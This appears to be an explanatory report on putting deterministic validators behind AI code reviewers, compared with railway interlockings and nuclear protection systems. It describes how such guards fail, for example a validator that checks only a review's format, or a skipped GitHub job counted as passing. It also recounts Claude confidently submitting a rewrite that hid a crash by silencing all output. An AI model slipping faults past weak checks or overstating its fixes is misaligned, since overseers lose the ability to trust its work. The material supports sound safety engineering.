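# Deterministic checks after AI code review: what railway interlocking and nuclear shutdown systems predict

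## Background: AI code review, deterministic checks and interlocks

In AI code review, a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text and code) reads a proposed software change and reports defects in it, or approves or rejects it. A model in this role is an AI reviewer. Many teams also check the change with a compiler, a test suite, a static analyser (a tool that looks for faults in code without running it) or a proof checker. Such a program is a deterministic validator. It has no learned parts, it always gives the same accept or reject verdict for the same input, and a change goes in only if it accepts.

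Railways and nuclear plants have long used something similar. On a railway, a signaller may ask for a signal to turn green, but a separate device lets it turn green only when the track ahead meets fixed conditions. A device or program that blocks an action unless fixed safety conditions hold, whoever asks for it, is called an interlock.

### How a change reaches the main branch

A software team keeps its program in a repository, a shared store of the files and their past versions. The team builds its product from one version, the main branch. To change the program, a developer works on a separate branch, saves the edits in steps, uploads them (a "push") and opens a pull request. This is a page that shows which lines the change adds and removes, with a description of its purpose. Colleagues read the change there and ask for corrections. Meanwhile, a server builds the program with the change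 and runs the tests. Once the change meets the team's rules, typically one approval from a colleague and no failed checks, it merges into the main branch.

Code review is meant to catch mistakes the author missed, but a good reviewer also asks whether the change solves the right problem and whether others will be able to maintain it. This requires knowing what the team wants, which the code may not record. Human review is slow and not always good. According to Microsoft's account of its own reviews, reported by Winaero in 2025, reviewers of large changes tend to look at syntax rather than logic and so miss critical problems.

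When AI takes over both jobs, the pipeline runs like this. An agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps and runs tools as it goes, receives a task in plain language, edits the files and opens the pull request. An AI reviewer then reads the change. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes one such reviewer, which belongs to GitHub, the code-hosting site. It explores the surrounding repository, reads linked issues and earlier pull requests, and attaches comments to ranges of lines, often with a fix ready to apply. In 29% of its reviews it leaves no comment at all. Last comes the validator, which accepts or rejects. (In practice the tests often run while the review is still going on. The order matters less than the rule that nothing merges without the validator's acceptance.)

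Teams differ in how much power they give the AI reviewer. If it only comments, and no person has to approve, the validator alone decides what merges. If it votes, a change needs both its approval and the validator's acceptance, so the reviewer can block a change but can't force one through. A team that let the reviewer's approval override a failed check would no longer have an interlock.

### How much code AI writes and reviews

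Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, filed a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. Drawing on the filing, Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line, and Claude does some of the reviewing too. Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or give the share of generated code that reaches users without human edits.

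An earlier Anthropic report, which The Decoder summarised, put Claude's share of production code above 80% in mid-2026, and code per engineer in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level. A rise from eight times to 45 times in one quarter would be startling, so the two documents may well use different measures. Under either figure, an engineer who tried to read everything one colleague submits would have many times more to read than two years ago.

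AI's share of new code has also risen at Google, from 25% in 2024 to 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google's engineers still approve that code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The same article explains why nobody can state a share for the whole industry. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, asked developers and their managers how much of the code they had committed or contributed in 2025 was AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted, and the 979 answers averaged 42%. A survey for the software company New Relic asked 200 technology managers about their organisations' weekly output, and 67% put AI's share between 51% and 75%. The two surveys asked different questions, and both drew on people or companies that already used AI,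 so both probably overstate the share for the industry as a whole.

GitHub's data bear more directly on review because they count pull requests. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents drafted 110 million requests in September, roughly six times the March number. Dividing each month's agent-drafted count by its share gives a total that rose from a little over 100 million requests in March to about 270 million in September. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers also pushed code 17.9 billion times in the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Human reviewers probably could not have kept pace with this growth.

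Teams have therefore handed part of the reviewing to machines as well. GitHub released its AI reviewer for general use in April 2025, and *Copilot code review now generally available* (GitHub, 2025) presented it as help with basic reviews while the author waited for a human one. By March 2026 it was doing more than one in five of all code reviews on the site, and over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. Winaero (2025) reported that Microsoft was extending AI review to as many as 90% of its own pull requests. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the reviewer could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. If a team's rules allow it, one model can now write a change and another can review it, with a deterministic check as the only other barrier before it is merged.

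Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build successive frontier models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

### Checking the code and checking the review

The phrase "a deterministic check after AI review" can mean that a validator examines the code itself or only what the AI reviewer wrote about the code. These two arrangements give very different assurances.

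Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, gives a formal account of checking the code. Each step of the work pairs a generator, which is the language model, with a guard, which is a deterministic function. The guard takes the generated code together with its context, including the requirements or tests for that step, and returns two things: a verdict, pass or fail, and a text that explains a failure, such as a compiler's error log. Only the verdict affects the workflow. If *s* is the current state of the workflow and *T* the rule that updates it, then

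*T*(*s*, fail) = *s*.

The workflow advances only when the model's output passes the check. If the output fails, the workflow stays where it was. The model then gets an explanation of the failure, along with a record of its failed attempts, and tries again. After a fixed number of retries, the procedure stops and returns a failure.

Thompson tried this on three coding tasks with 13 small language models. Among the models that could follow instructions well enough to take part, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, using 1.2 to 2.1 times the compute of a single attempt. Three tasks is a small sample, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. The design also has an inherent limit, because a pass shows only that the code met the conditions the guard tests. A guard that checks only syntax passes any well-formed program, including one that does the wrong thing.

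Checking the review looks similar from outside to checking the code. Suppose an agent changes a shop's payment code and accidentally makes it charge a customer twice if the connection drops. The AI reviewer misses this and returns a structured report with the verdict "approve", the file name, lines 40 to 58 and severity "none". The validator confirms that the report has all its required fields, that "approve" is a permitted verdict, that the file belongs to the change and that lines 40 to 58 exist. The report passes all these checks, so the validator accepts it and the double charge goes into the product.

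Such a check is still useful, because language models sometimes cite lines that don't exist and other software can't process a malformed report. But it doesn't check what the code says, so it would accept the same report whatever lines 40 to 58 contained. The railway equivalent would be a clerk who confirms that the signaller has filled in the request form correctly but never looks at the track. Anyone assessing a real pipeline has to find out whether it checks the code's content or only the report's validity, since "deterministic" describes both. The term means only that the same input always gets the same verdict, and that verdict can be wrong.

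### What the validator would have to establish

A *specification* is a written statement, precise enough to check, of what a system must or must not do. "The function returns the list in ascending order" is a specification, but a poor one, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

*Semantic correctness* means the code does what its users need, which may be more than its written specification requires. The function that returns an empty list meets its specification but is semantically wrong, because its callers wanted their items back.

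In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits describes a similar case. The engineer maintains Vendetect, a tool that finds code copied from one repository into another. It crashed for one user, who asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated recursive function (one that calls itself), rewrote it and submitted a long, confident pull request. The change stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. The original function was correct. The crash occurred because the user's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and the Mac's file system treated those names as identical.

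That change failed the project's unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual parts, so a pipeline that ran them would have rejected it. A pipeline that checked only whether the code still crashed would have merged it, although that check is also deterministic.

In another example from the article, which is harder to settle, the engineer asked three leading models of the time to translate a one-line C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three gave the obvious translation. But C integers have a maximum size, and C doesn't define what happens when a sum exceeds it, whereas Python produces a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that the models failed to flag. One could reply that the translation breaks no written rule, because C has none for that case, and that it goes wrong only if another part of the program relied on what a particular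 compiler did, such as wrapping round to a negative number. Whether the translation is correct therefore depends on what the original programmer was relying on, which no validator can check until someone writes it down.

A *critical property* is a condition whose violation counts as a dangerous failure. For example, two trains must never occupy the same section of track, and no user of a messaging service may read another user's messages. A critical property is usually much smaller than a full specification, so it is easier to state and check. Some are still awkward to state. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever secret it handles, because an attacker who can measure timing differences may recover the secret. Most programming languages have no way to express this requirement, and Trail of Bits had to extend a widely used set of compiler tools so that compilers would preserve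 it.

A check is *sound* if it never accepts anything that violates the property it checks. A type checker that rejects every program that might add a number to text is sound for that property, even if some of the rejected programs would have run without trouble. A sound check isn't necessarily useful, since a check that rejects every change is sound for any property. Soundness also applies to one property at a time, so a check can be sound for types and still accept code that charges a customer twice.

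The *safe state* is the condition a system falls back to when permission is refused. A railway signal stays red, a reactor shuts down, and a code change does not merge. Refusing a code change usually does little harm, because the existing version keeps running. It does more harm when the existing version has a security hole that the change would have fixed.

### Formal verification, model checking and theorem proving

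Testing runs a program on some inputs and checks the results. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a specification for every input or in every situation the model allows.

*Model checking* explores every state that a system can reach. For example, two trains wait at opposite ends of a single-track section, each behind its own signal. Each train is either waiting or in the section, and each signal is red or green, which makes 16 combinations. The control program turns a signal green whenever the section is empty. A model checker starts with both trains waiting and both signals red, and follows every step that the rules permit. It reports a counterexample: the first signal turns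 green, the second turns green because the section is still empty, the first train enters, and then the second does. The engineer adds the condition that the other signal must be red and runs the tool again. This time it finds no reachable state with both trains in the section, which proves that this model rules out that collision risk.

The method is difficult to apply to large systems because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so 100 variables give about 10³⁰. Practical tools process large sets of states together rather than one by one, but they still can't handle a big enough system.

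*Theorem proving* builds a proof in formal logic instead. For the two trains, it would show that the property holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it, so it always holds. This method, called induction, also works when the number of states is infinite. People usually have to supply the ideas for the proof, though AI increasingly does. A small deterministic program, the proof checker, then confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before. A wrong step fails the check no matter who wrote the proof or how, and a proof checker requires less trust in the author than any other deterministic validator.

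Neither method confirms that the specification is right. For example, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved to return its list in ascending order.

Trail of Bits lists formal verification among the things software would need before developers could stop reading code. It wants tools that can prove that a model's edit preserves a program's intended behaviour, which it calls hard but not impossible. Ordinary compilers only translate a program faithfully, whether or not the program does what its developers intended.

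### The question

In rail and nuclear practice, a simple component that engineers have verified independently can override a complex one that they could not verify as thoroughly. A team that puts a deterministic validator behind an AI reviewer uses the same arrangement and may hope for the same confidence in the result. But a railway interlock enforces a fairly short list of conditions that engineers can write down before the first train runs, whereas each pull request has a new purpose. Does letting a simple, verified check override the AI reviewer make AI code review trustworthy too?

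## How rail and nuclear systems separate the request from the decision

On a modern railway, a supervision program often requests the routes. It holds the timetable, follows each train and requests a route when a train nears a junction, which is called automatic route setting. A signaller can request the same route by hand. Both kinds of request go to the interlocking, which, as Bellini, Nesi and Zaza describe it, displays a stop signal unless the route is clear and safe.

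Most computer-based interlockings have two parts, according to Wikipedia's *Computer-based interlocking*. One carries out the safety requirements and the other handles "non-vital" controls and indications. The route-setting software is also outside the safety part. A bug in that software can delay every train on the line but can't make two trains collide unless the interlocking also fails. The railway can therefore let the route-setting program grow large and change often.

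### From request to release

Engineers divide the track into sections and fit each one with equipment that detects whether a train is there. A common design, the track circuit, runs a small current through the rails, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. A broken wire or dead battery also interrupts the current, so these faults register as a train and keep the signal red. Points are movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another. A route is a path from one signal to the next, with every set of points along it in a stated position.

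A request goes through five steps:

1. The route-setting program or the signaller names a route.
2. The interlocking checks that the sections are clear, that the points lie correctly or are free to move, and that no conflicting route is locked. If any condition fails, it refuses and nothing moves.
3. If all the conditions hold, it locks the route. It moves the points, holds them in place and refuses any request that conflicts.
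4. Detectors confirm that the points have arrived, and the signal turns green. The checks continue, so the signal goes back to red if a section shows a train or a detector no longer finds the points in position.
5. The train passes the signal, which turns red behind it. The interlocking releases the route once the train has occupied and left the sections in the expected order. One section that flickers from occupied to clear is not enough, because a faulty detector could do that while a train stood on the points.

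A signaller can also cancel a route. If a train is already close, the signal turns red at once but the points stay locked for a set time, because the train may not be able to stop before it reaches them.

### A junction with two routes

Suppose a main line and a branch join at one set of points outside a station. Signal S1 stands on the main line and signal S2 on the branch. Section J contains the points, and section C leads from there to the platform. An interlocking table for trains entering the station has two rows:

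| Route | Signal | Points must lie | Sections must be clear | Must not be locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: main line to platform | S1 | straight | J and C | route 2 |
| 2: branch to platform | S2 | diverging | J and C | route 1 |

Each row translates into a Boolean condition, a formula whose parts are all true or false. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ mean that route 1 or route 2 is locked, *N* that the detectors find the points straight, and *J* and *C* that those sections are occupied. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the interlocking may lock route 1 if

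¬*L*₂ ∧ ¬*J* ∧ ¬*C*,

and it may show green at S1 only while

*L*₁ ∧ ¬*L*₂ ∧ *N* ∧ ¬*J* ∧ ¬*C*.

Five true-or-false values have 32 combinations, and exactly one of them turns S1 green.

At the start, both sections are empty, neither route is locked and the points lie towards the branch. The route-setting program requests route 1 for a main-line train. All three locking conditions hold, so the interlocking locks route 1 and starts to move the points. *N* is still false, and S1 stays red for the few seconds the points take to move. Then *N* becomes true and S1 turns green.

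A train arrives on the branch, and the program requests route 2. Both sections are still clear, but *L*₁ is true, so the interlocking rejects the request and S2 stays red. The main-line train enters J, which turns S1 red, and then moves into C. Route 1 releases once J is clear behind it. The interlocking then rejects a second request for route 2 because C is occupied. The branch train gets its signal only after the main-line train has left C.

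An engineer has to draw up such a table for every station, and a wrong entry makes the interlocking wrong. *A Topology-Independent Model for Railway Interlocking Systems*, by Roanes-Lozano and Laita, instead represents the station as a graph of track sections. The model calculates which sections a train could reach with the switches and signals as they stand, and uses the result to determine whether a change to a switch or signal is safe to authorise. The same short program works for any layout, although someone still has to describe the layout correctly.

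### Safe requests that go wrong

For trains leaving the station, the same points form a fork. Suppose a train for the harbour should take the branch, but the route-setting program has the wrong destination and requests the main line. The interlocking grants the request because the sections are clear, the points are free and no conflicting route is locked. Its table doesn't include where the train is supposed to go, so the interlocking can't catch the error, and the passengers travel safely to the wrong town.

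Deadlock is harder to foresee because every request leading to it can be correct. Suppose a single-track line has one passing place, a short stretch of double track where trains can pass each other. Two eastbound trains arrive one after the other and fill both tracks. Meanwhile, a westbound train leaves the next station and enters the single track east of the passing place. Each train moved onto clear track with no conflicting route locked. But now neither eastbound train can leave, because the westbound train blocks the track ahead, and the westbound train can't enter, because both tracks are full. The interlocking correctly holds all three signals at red until someone backs a train out.

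The signaller or the route-setting program must avoid this by looking several moves ahead. Software teams have a similar problem when two changes each pass the tests alone but break the program together. Testing the combined version before merging the second change will catch some of these cases. Repeating the check would not help with the harbour train, because a check that lacks the destination will return the same result every time.

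### ELEKTRA and the safety bag

Early electric interlockings used relays, which are electrically operated switches. When computers replaced them, the interlocking became a large program, and a mistake in that program could turn the wrong signal green. One remedy is a *safety bag*. EN 50128, for many years the European standard for railway software, described it as an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and is written to a different specification. It is meant to ensure that the main computer acts safely, though not necessarily correctly. The main program has to work out how to carry out a request, while the safety bag only has to recognise and block dangerous commands.

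Alcatel Austria, the main supplier of Austrian signalling, followed this approach in its ELEKTRA interlocking. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, report that development began in 1985, the first system entered service in 1989 and about 15 were in operation by 1995. ELEKTRA uses two channels of different design to guard against design faults. Alcatel also triplicated equipment so that the system could keep working when a unit broke down, but triplication doesn't protect against design faults because all three copies of a program contain the same fault.

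Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), who designed the checking channel, described it in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* as a "safety module" that makes its checks with a production system. A production system is a set of if-then rules that a general-purpose program applies to the current facts. The designers were building a complete prototype for ELEKTRA with roughly 100 to 200 safety assertions, each written as rules. One such rule might reject any command to move a set of points while a train is on them. By their account, the checker was rule-based, at least in the prototype.

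The paper's title is a little misleading today. In 1987, rule-based programs counted as artificial intelligence, and the team wrote the module in OPS83, an AI programming language. But engineers supplied the rules, and the program learned nothing from data. By present standards, the "AI" part of ELEKTRA was a deterministic validator that checked conventional software.

The ELEKTRA design stayed in use for many years. In 2002 Alcatel delivered a system for the marshalling yard at Wels, with 188 sets of points. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reported it as the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria. Thales, which later took over the product, advertised it with "two different software channels". These accounts come largely from the suppliers, and we can't tell from a long service life how many errors the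 second channel caught.

Separate specifications don't prevent every common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats two protections at once. If both teams misread the same signalling rule, both channels will allow the same dangerous move. Still, ELEKTRA is a useful model for a team deciding what to put behind its AI reviewer. A validator built from a separately written list of forbidden outcomes is closer to a safety bag than a second copy of the reviewer, which is like another computer running the same program.

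### Control and protection in a nuclear plant

A reactor's control system constantly moves control rods and adjusts pumps and valves to keep power and temperature where the operators want them. The protection system monitors a small set of measurements, such as pressure and neutron flux. If any measurement passes a fixed limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down by dropping rods into the core.

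US federal regulations require nuclear plants to keep their control and protection systems separate. Under General Design Criterion 24, if any single control component or any component the two systems share fails, the rest of the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. The rule guards against failures such as a shared pressure sensor sticking at a low reading. The control system would raise the pressure to compensate, and a protection system that relied on that sensor alone would not detect the rise.

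Many plants have more than two layers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a ladder of control, limitation and shutdown systems. A limitation system makes moderate corrections, such as reducing power, before conditions get bad enough for a shutdown. Towards the top of the ladder the systems have less to do, which makes them easier to verify. (Britain's Sizewell B even has a second protection system, without software, behind its computer-based one.)

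A railway interlocking gives permission before each move, while a reactor protection system acts only after the plant has passed a limit, whatever the cause, and doesn't approve the control system's actions beforehand. The check before a merge works like the interlocking. The software counterpart of reactor protection, which a team can use as well, would be a monitor on the running program that switches off a new feature when, say, failed payments pass a set rate.

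The quality of the control side matters even when the protection system works as designed. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC), describes an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips (shuts itself off) more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down as well. The AI never touches the protection system, but it makes the plant rely on that system more often, and any protection system has some chance of failing each time it is needed. Similarly, an AI agent that submits more faulty changes gives the validator more chances to let one through.

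### What standards and regulators say about AI

Safety standards grade a function by its *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. A railway function at SIL 4 must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking is at SIL 4 and door management is at SIL 3. The paper adds that railways do not currently use AI for functions that need the higher levels.

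IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, marks AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, but the entry covers only AI for fault correction, in which software diagnoses and repairs faults as it runs. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the reasons are that AI may make it harder to show that software meets its safety specification, contains no design faults, is simple enough to understand, behaves predictably and can be tested. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) reports that EN 50128 similarly mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to predict and correct faults and plan maintenance, and only at SIL 0, the least demanding level. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) agrees and adds that AI was not recommended at any higher level. The table in EN 50128 that discouraged AI also recommended safety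 bags.

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, because a developer may still use the technique after justifying it in writing. For nuclear plants, *Foreseeing the Impact* describes AI as banned at high integrity levels under IEC 60880, the standard for nuclear safety software. The three regulators are less strict and say the standard may well apply to AI systems or at least serve as a starting point.

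CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, replaced EN 50128 with EN 50716, *Railway Applications*, in 2023. The Slovak edition set 30 October 2026 as the end date for the old standard in Slovakia. EN 50716 lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" among techniques for software architecture. Critical Software, a safety software developer, states in *AI in Railway Software* that this entry prohibits AI in the architecture at any safety integrity level (SIL). That may overstate it, because CENELEC's draft guidance also sets out what a developer would have to do when machine learning implements a function with a SIL.

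That guidance belongs to an amendment CENELEC put out for comment in April 2026. BSI's *NWIP EN 50716:2023/prA1 Railway Applications*, the British standards body's notice of the project, says the provisions on AI will not be relaxed because mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI in such settings do not exist yet. The foreword to the draft, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), confirms that the amendment adds no new technical requirements. The draft text in *Railway Applications*, a page from the standards shop iTeh, lists problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving, including getting sufficiently complete training data, verifying software whose structure engineers can't analyse, and confirming that it has learned the right function.

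More important for code review, the draft clarifies that the table discouraging AI is for software that runs on the railway, and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. A developer could therefore use a language model to write or review interlocking code, subject to the rules for tools. EN 50716 sorts tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, can't affect the finished program. T2 tools check the program, so they may miss a fault but can't add one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that becomes part of it. By these definitions, an AI reviewer that only reports defects would belong in T2 and a coding agent in T3. A reviewer that offers ready-made fixes, as GitHub's does, would move into T3 as soon as someone applied one.

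ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety, comes closest to naming this arrangement directly. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for developing one, and conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. As a technical report, it describes methods but imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements.

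In their paper, the nuclear regulators CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also favour this arrangement. They suggest deploying "the simplest possible technology in conjunction with AI", so that unknown failures do no harm. If conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs, trust can rest on the whole design rather than on the AI component, whose probability of failure nobody can yet calculate. The regulators also distinguish AI whose output people can verify before anyone acts on it from AI that acts too fast for that. A pull request is the easier case, since a merge can wait until someone has verified the output. But the regulators warn that conventional technology can't always step in effectively, and they state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

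The principle that a learned component may propose an action but a simple one decides is an interpretation of practice, not a written rule. The written rules separate protection from control, recommend independent monitors and discourage AI inside safety functions. Together, they allow AI to request actions, but none guarantees that a system built this way will be safe.

### A guard needs a true picture of the world

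Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the general case for this arrangement in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They start from the safety engineering principle that testing a critical component is not enough, and that engineers must also know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need. Nobody knows this about a large learned model, so they conclude that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted black box and check its output from outside, using a guard made of well-understood conventional software where possible. They argue that more effort should go into using AI safely than into making the AI itself safe.

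They raise the main objection themselves. A self-driving car might have a guard that calculates stopping distances and blocks any unsafe manoeuvre. The calculation may be provably correct, but it relies on a learned vision system to list nearby objects. If the vision system misses a cyclist, the guard approves a manoeuvre that hits the cyclist. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that assurance depends on an accurate model of the world, and that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model built by machine learning. In an earlier report on autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) consider it reasonable to keep machine learning out of the guards, but warn that a guard and the system it watches can fail together if they share inputs.

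Railways largely avoid the problem because a track circuit detects a train without recognising anything. But rust or crushed leaves on the rails can insulate the wheels and stop the circuit from detecting a train. Westinghouse Brake and Signal's patent application *Railway control signal dynamic input interlocking systems* describes another weakness, which is that an equipment failure may go unnoticed until a signal or a set of points has to change.

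A code validator has more exact information about what it checks than either a car or an interlocking does, since it reads the text of the change itself, but it lacks a reliable account of what the code is for. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional software can check some AI-generated solutions, but for general-purpose models that do office work and programming, they write that "it is not easy to specify correctness, nor to check for it". They argue from engineering principles in their papers and don't measure how often guards fail. Their argument is convincing for a property that a team can write down, such as "no user may read another user's messages". For everything else about a change, the guard has nothing to compare the code with, and the team still depends on how good the AI reviewer is.

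### What happens after a refusal

A red signal stops the train. Bloomfield and Rushby use a halted train as an example of a safe failure, and it mostly is one, although passengers stuck in a tunnel may need rescuing. A reactor's safe state is less simple because it depends on other equipment working. After a shutdown, the fuel still gives off several per cent of its full-power heat, so pumps must keep cooling it.

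Rejecting a change leaves the old code running, so it causes little disruption compared with halting a train, though false rejections have drawbacks of their own. But this safe state is only as safe as the old code, and rejecting a repair prolongs the fault.

The systems also differ in when they check. An interlocking can turn a signal back to red when conditions change, and a reactor protection system monitors the reactor for as long as it runs. A validator checks the code once, before the merge, and the code may then run for years. Teams can often restore the previous version when something goes wrong, but that won't bring back a deleted database or undo a password leak.

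Railway engineers also design for the failure of the interlocking, so that signals show stop if the power is lost. A code pipeline doesn't do this automatically. On GitHub, if a condition in the team's settings skips a required job, GitHub reports the job as successful and the change can merge. To block the merge in that case, the team has to add a final check that passes only if every other check ran and accepted the change.

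## How railway safety software was proved, and what the proofs left out

An interlocking or a train-protection computer can override anyone on the railway, so its program has to be correct. Engineers first relied on testing to show that it was, but in Paris they learned early that testing could miss dangerous faults.

### SACEM

RATP, the Paris transport operator, wanted to run trains on the RER A suburban line every two minutes instead of every two and a half. The SACEM system, which entered service in 1989, made this possible by supervising the driver and braking the train if it went too fast. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, call it the first French signalling system in which software played a major role in safety.

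The software had already been through its validation tests when trials on the line showed unsafe behaviour. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that a few software experts then set out to prove the program correct without any tools, and found safety faults the test campaigns had missed. For each piece of code, they wrote down what had to be true before and after it ran, and proved that if the first condition held, running the code would make the second true.

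A proof of this kind is worthless if the "afterwards" statements are wrong, and the certification authorities asked for an extra check on them. The team therefore wrote a formal specification of the finished safety modules and derived the statements again from it. According to Dehbonei and Mejia, the new statements were more complete.

By 2016, RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation. Testing and hardware also contributed to that record, so it is weak evidence for the effect of proof alone. The faults are better evidence, because testing had already missed them.

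### Refinement and proof obligations

Jean-Raymond Abrial, one of the SACEM experts, devised the B method for writing software and its proof together. A developer starts with a short mathematical description of what a module does, then adds detail in steps, called *refinements*, until a program can translate the result into ordinary code. In the first version, for example, the module might keep a set of occupied track sections. A later version replaces the set with a list and adds a rule that no section appears on it twice.

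Each module also has an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every state. Dehbonei and Mejia give this one for a train-protection system:

*speed* > *limit* ⇒ *brake* = true.

In words, if the train is going faster than the limit, the emergency brake is on. Now suppose that one operation of the module takes a new reading *v* from the speed sensor and stores it as *speed*. From the text of that operation, a tool generates a *proof obligation*, a statement that must be true if the operation is to preserve the invariant:

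(*speed* > *limit* ⇒ *brake* = true) ⇒ (*v* > *limit* ⇒ *brake* = true).

This obligation is false when the old speed is 70, the limit is 80, the brake is off and the new reading is 90. The proof therefore fails, and the developer finds the mistake and makes the operation apply the brake whenever *v* exceeds the limit. The operation that receives a new limit also has an obligation, which can't be proved if the developer forgot that the limit may drop to 30 while the train is doing 70. The obligation covers every possible value, so nobody has to think of that case in advance, as a tester would.

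Each refinement has its own proof obligations, which require the more detailed version to do only what the earlier version allowed. Once the developers have proved all the obligations, the last version preserves the invariants of the first. An automatic prover proves most of them, and people guide the proofs of the rest.

But the module receives *limit* from outside. If that number is wrong, the brake stays off and the invariant still holds.

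### Météor and the Roissy shuttle

RATP paid for the development of an industrial toolset for B, called Atelier B. It then made its supplier, Matra Transport International, use the method for Météor, the driverless metro line 14 that opened in 1998. The proved software locates the trains, works out how far each may go, supervises their speed and brakes them. The shuttle at Roissy airport later used B for the same functions. ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, give the size of both projects:

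| | Météor | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | over 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share proved by hand | 8.1% | 3.3% |

Météor needed about 2,250 manual proofs, while the shuttle, although a larger project, needed about 1,440. Certified translators generated Ada code from the B text for both projects. The developers ran no unit tests on the safety-critical parts, only integration and system tests.

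Engineers can leave out unit tests only if they trust the translator. ClearSy, the company that now develops Atelier B, later used B for a controller that opens and closes platform doors. Lecomte (2007) explains in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that the engineers had no qualified translator for the controller's language and had to enter the program through a graphical editor. They therefore tested the program in the usual way, even though they had proved the B model.

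Lecomte, who works at ClearSy, also reports that nobody found a bug in Météor's software after the proofs, in later tests or in service, and that it was still at version 1.0 in 2007. However, RATP's own validation team did report problems. The team worked in parallel with the supplier, building 23 models of the safety functions and running more than 5,000 tests on a simulated line. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) lists 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across several versions. The supplier corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

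These accounts are hard to reconcile. The 110 anomalies may have come from early versions with unfinished proofs, or from code written outside B, but Boulanger and Gallardo don't break them down by source. I would still put more weight on the 400 criticisms.

The proofs took the specifications as given, so they could not have exposed problems in them. RATP found those problems because a second team read the specifications critically and modelled them independently. Line 14's good record is therefore due to that team as well as to the B method.

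### Model checking whole stations

Météor's developers wrote their code and its proof together. For interlockings, engineers more often take an existing design and run a model checker on it. In the 1990s this worked only for small stations or parts of larger ones, because bigger layouts have too many states to check. In a systematic study cited by ter Beek and colleagues, two leading model checkers, NuSMV and SPIN, could verify interlockings only for small networks.

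One remedy is to leave out every part of the interlocking that can't affect the property being checked. This works because most dependencies in an interlocking are local. For example, whether two trains can meet at the east end of a station rarely depends on the points at the west end. Another remedy is to divide the network and check each part separately.

Induction with a SAT solver avoids listing the states at all. A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Let *I*(*s*) mean that *s* is a starting state, *T*(*s*, *s*′) that the rules permit a step from *s* to *s*′, and *P*(*s*) that *s* is safe. The engineer gives the solver two formulas:

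*I*(*s*₀) ∧ ¬*P*(*s*₀)

*P*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ ¬*P*(*s*₁).

The first formula describes an unsafe initial state, and the second describes a step from a safe state to an unsafe one. If no values satisfy either formula, every state the interlocking can reach is safe.

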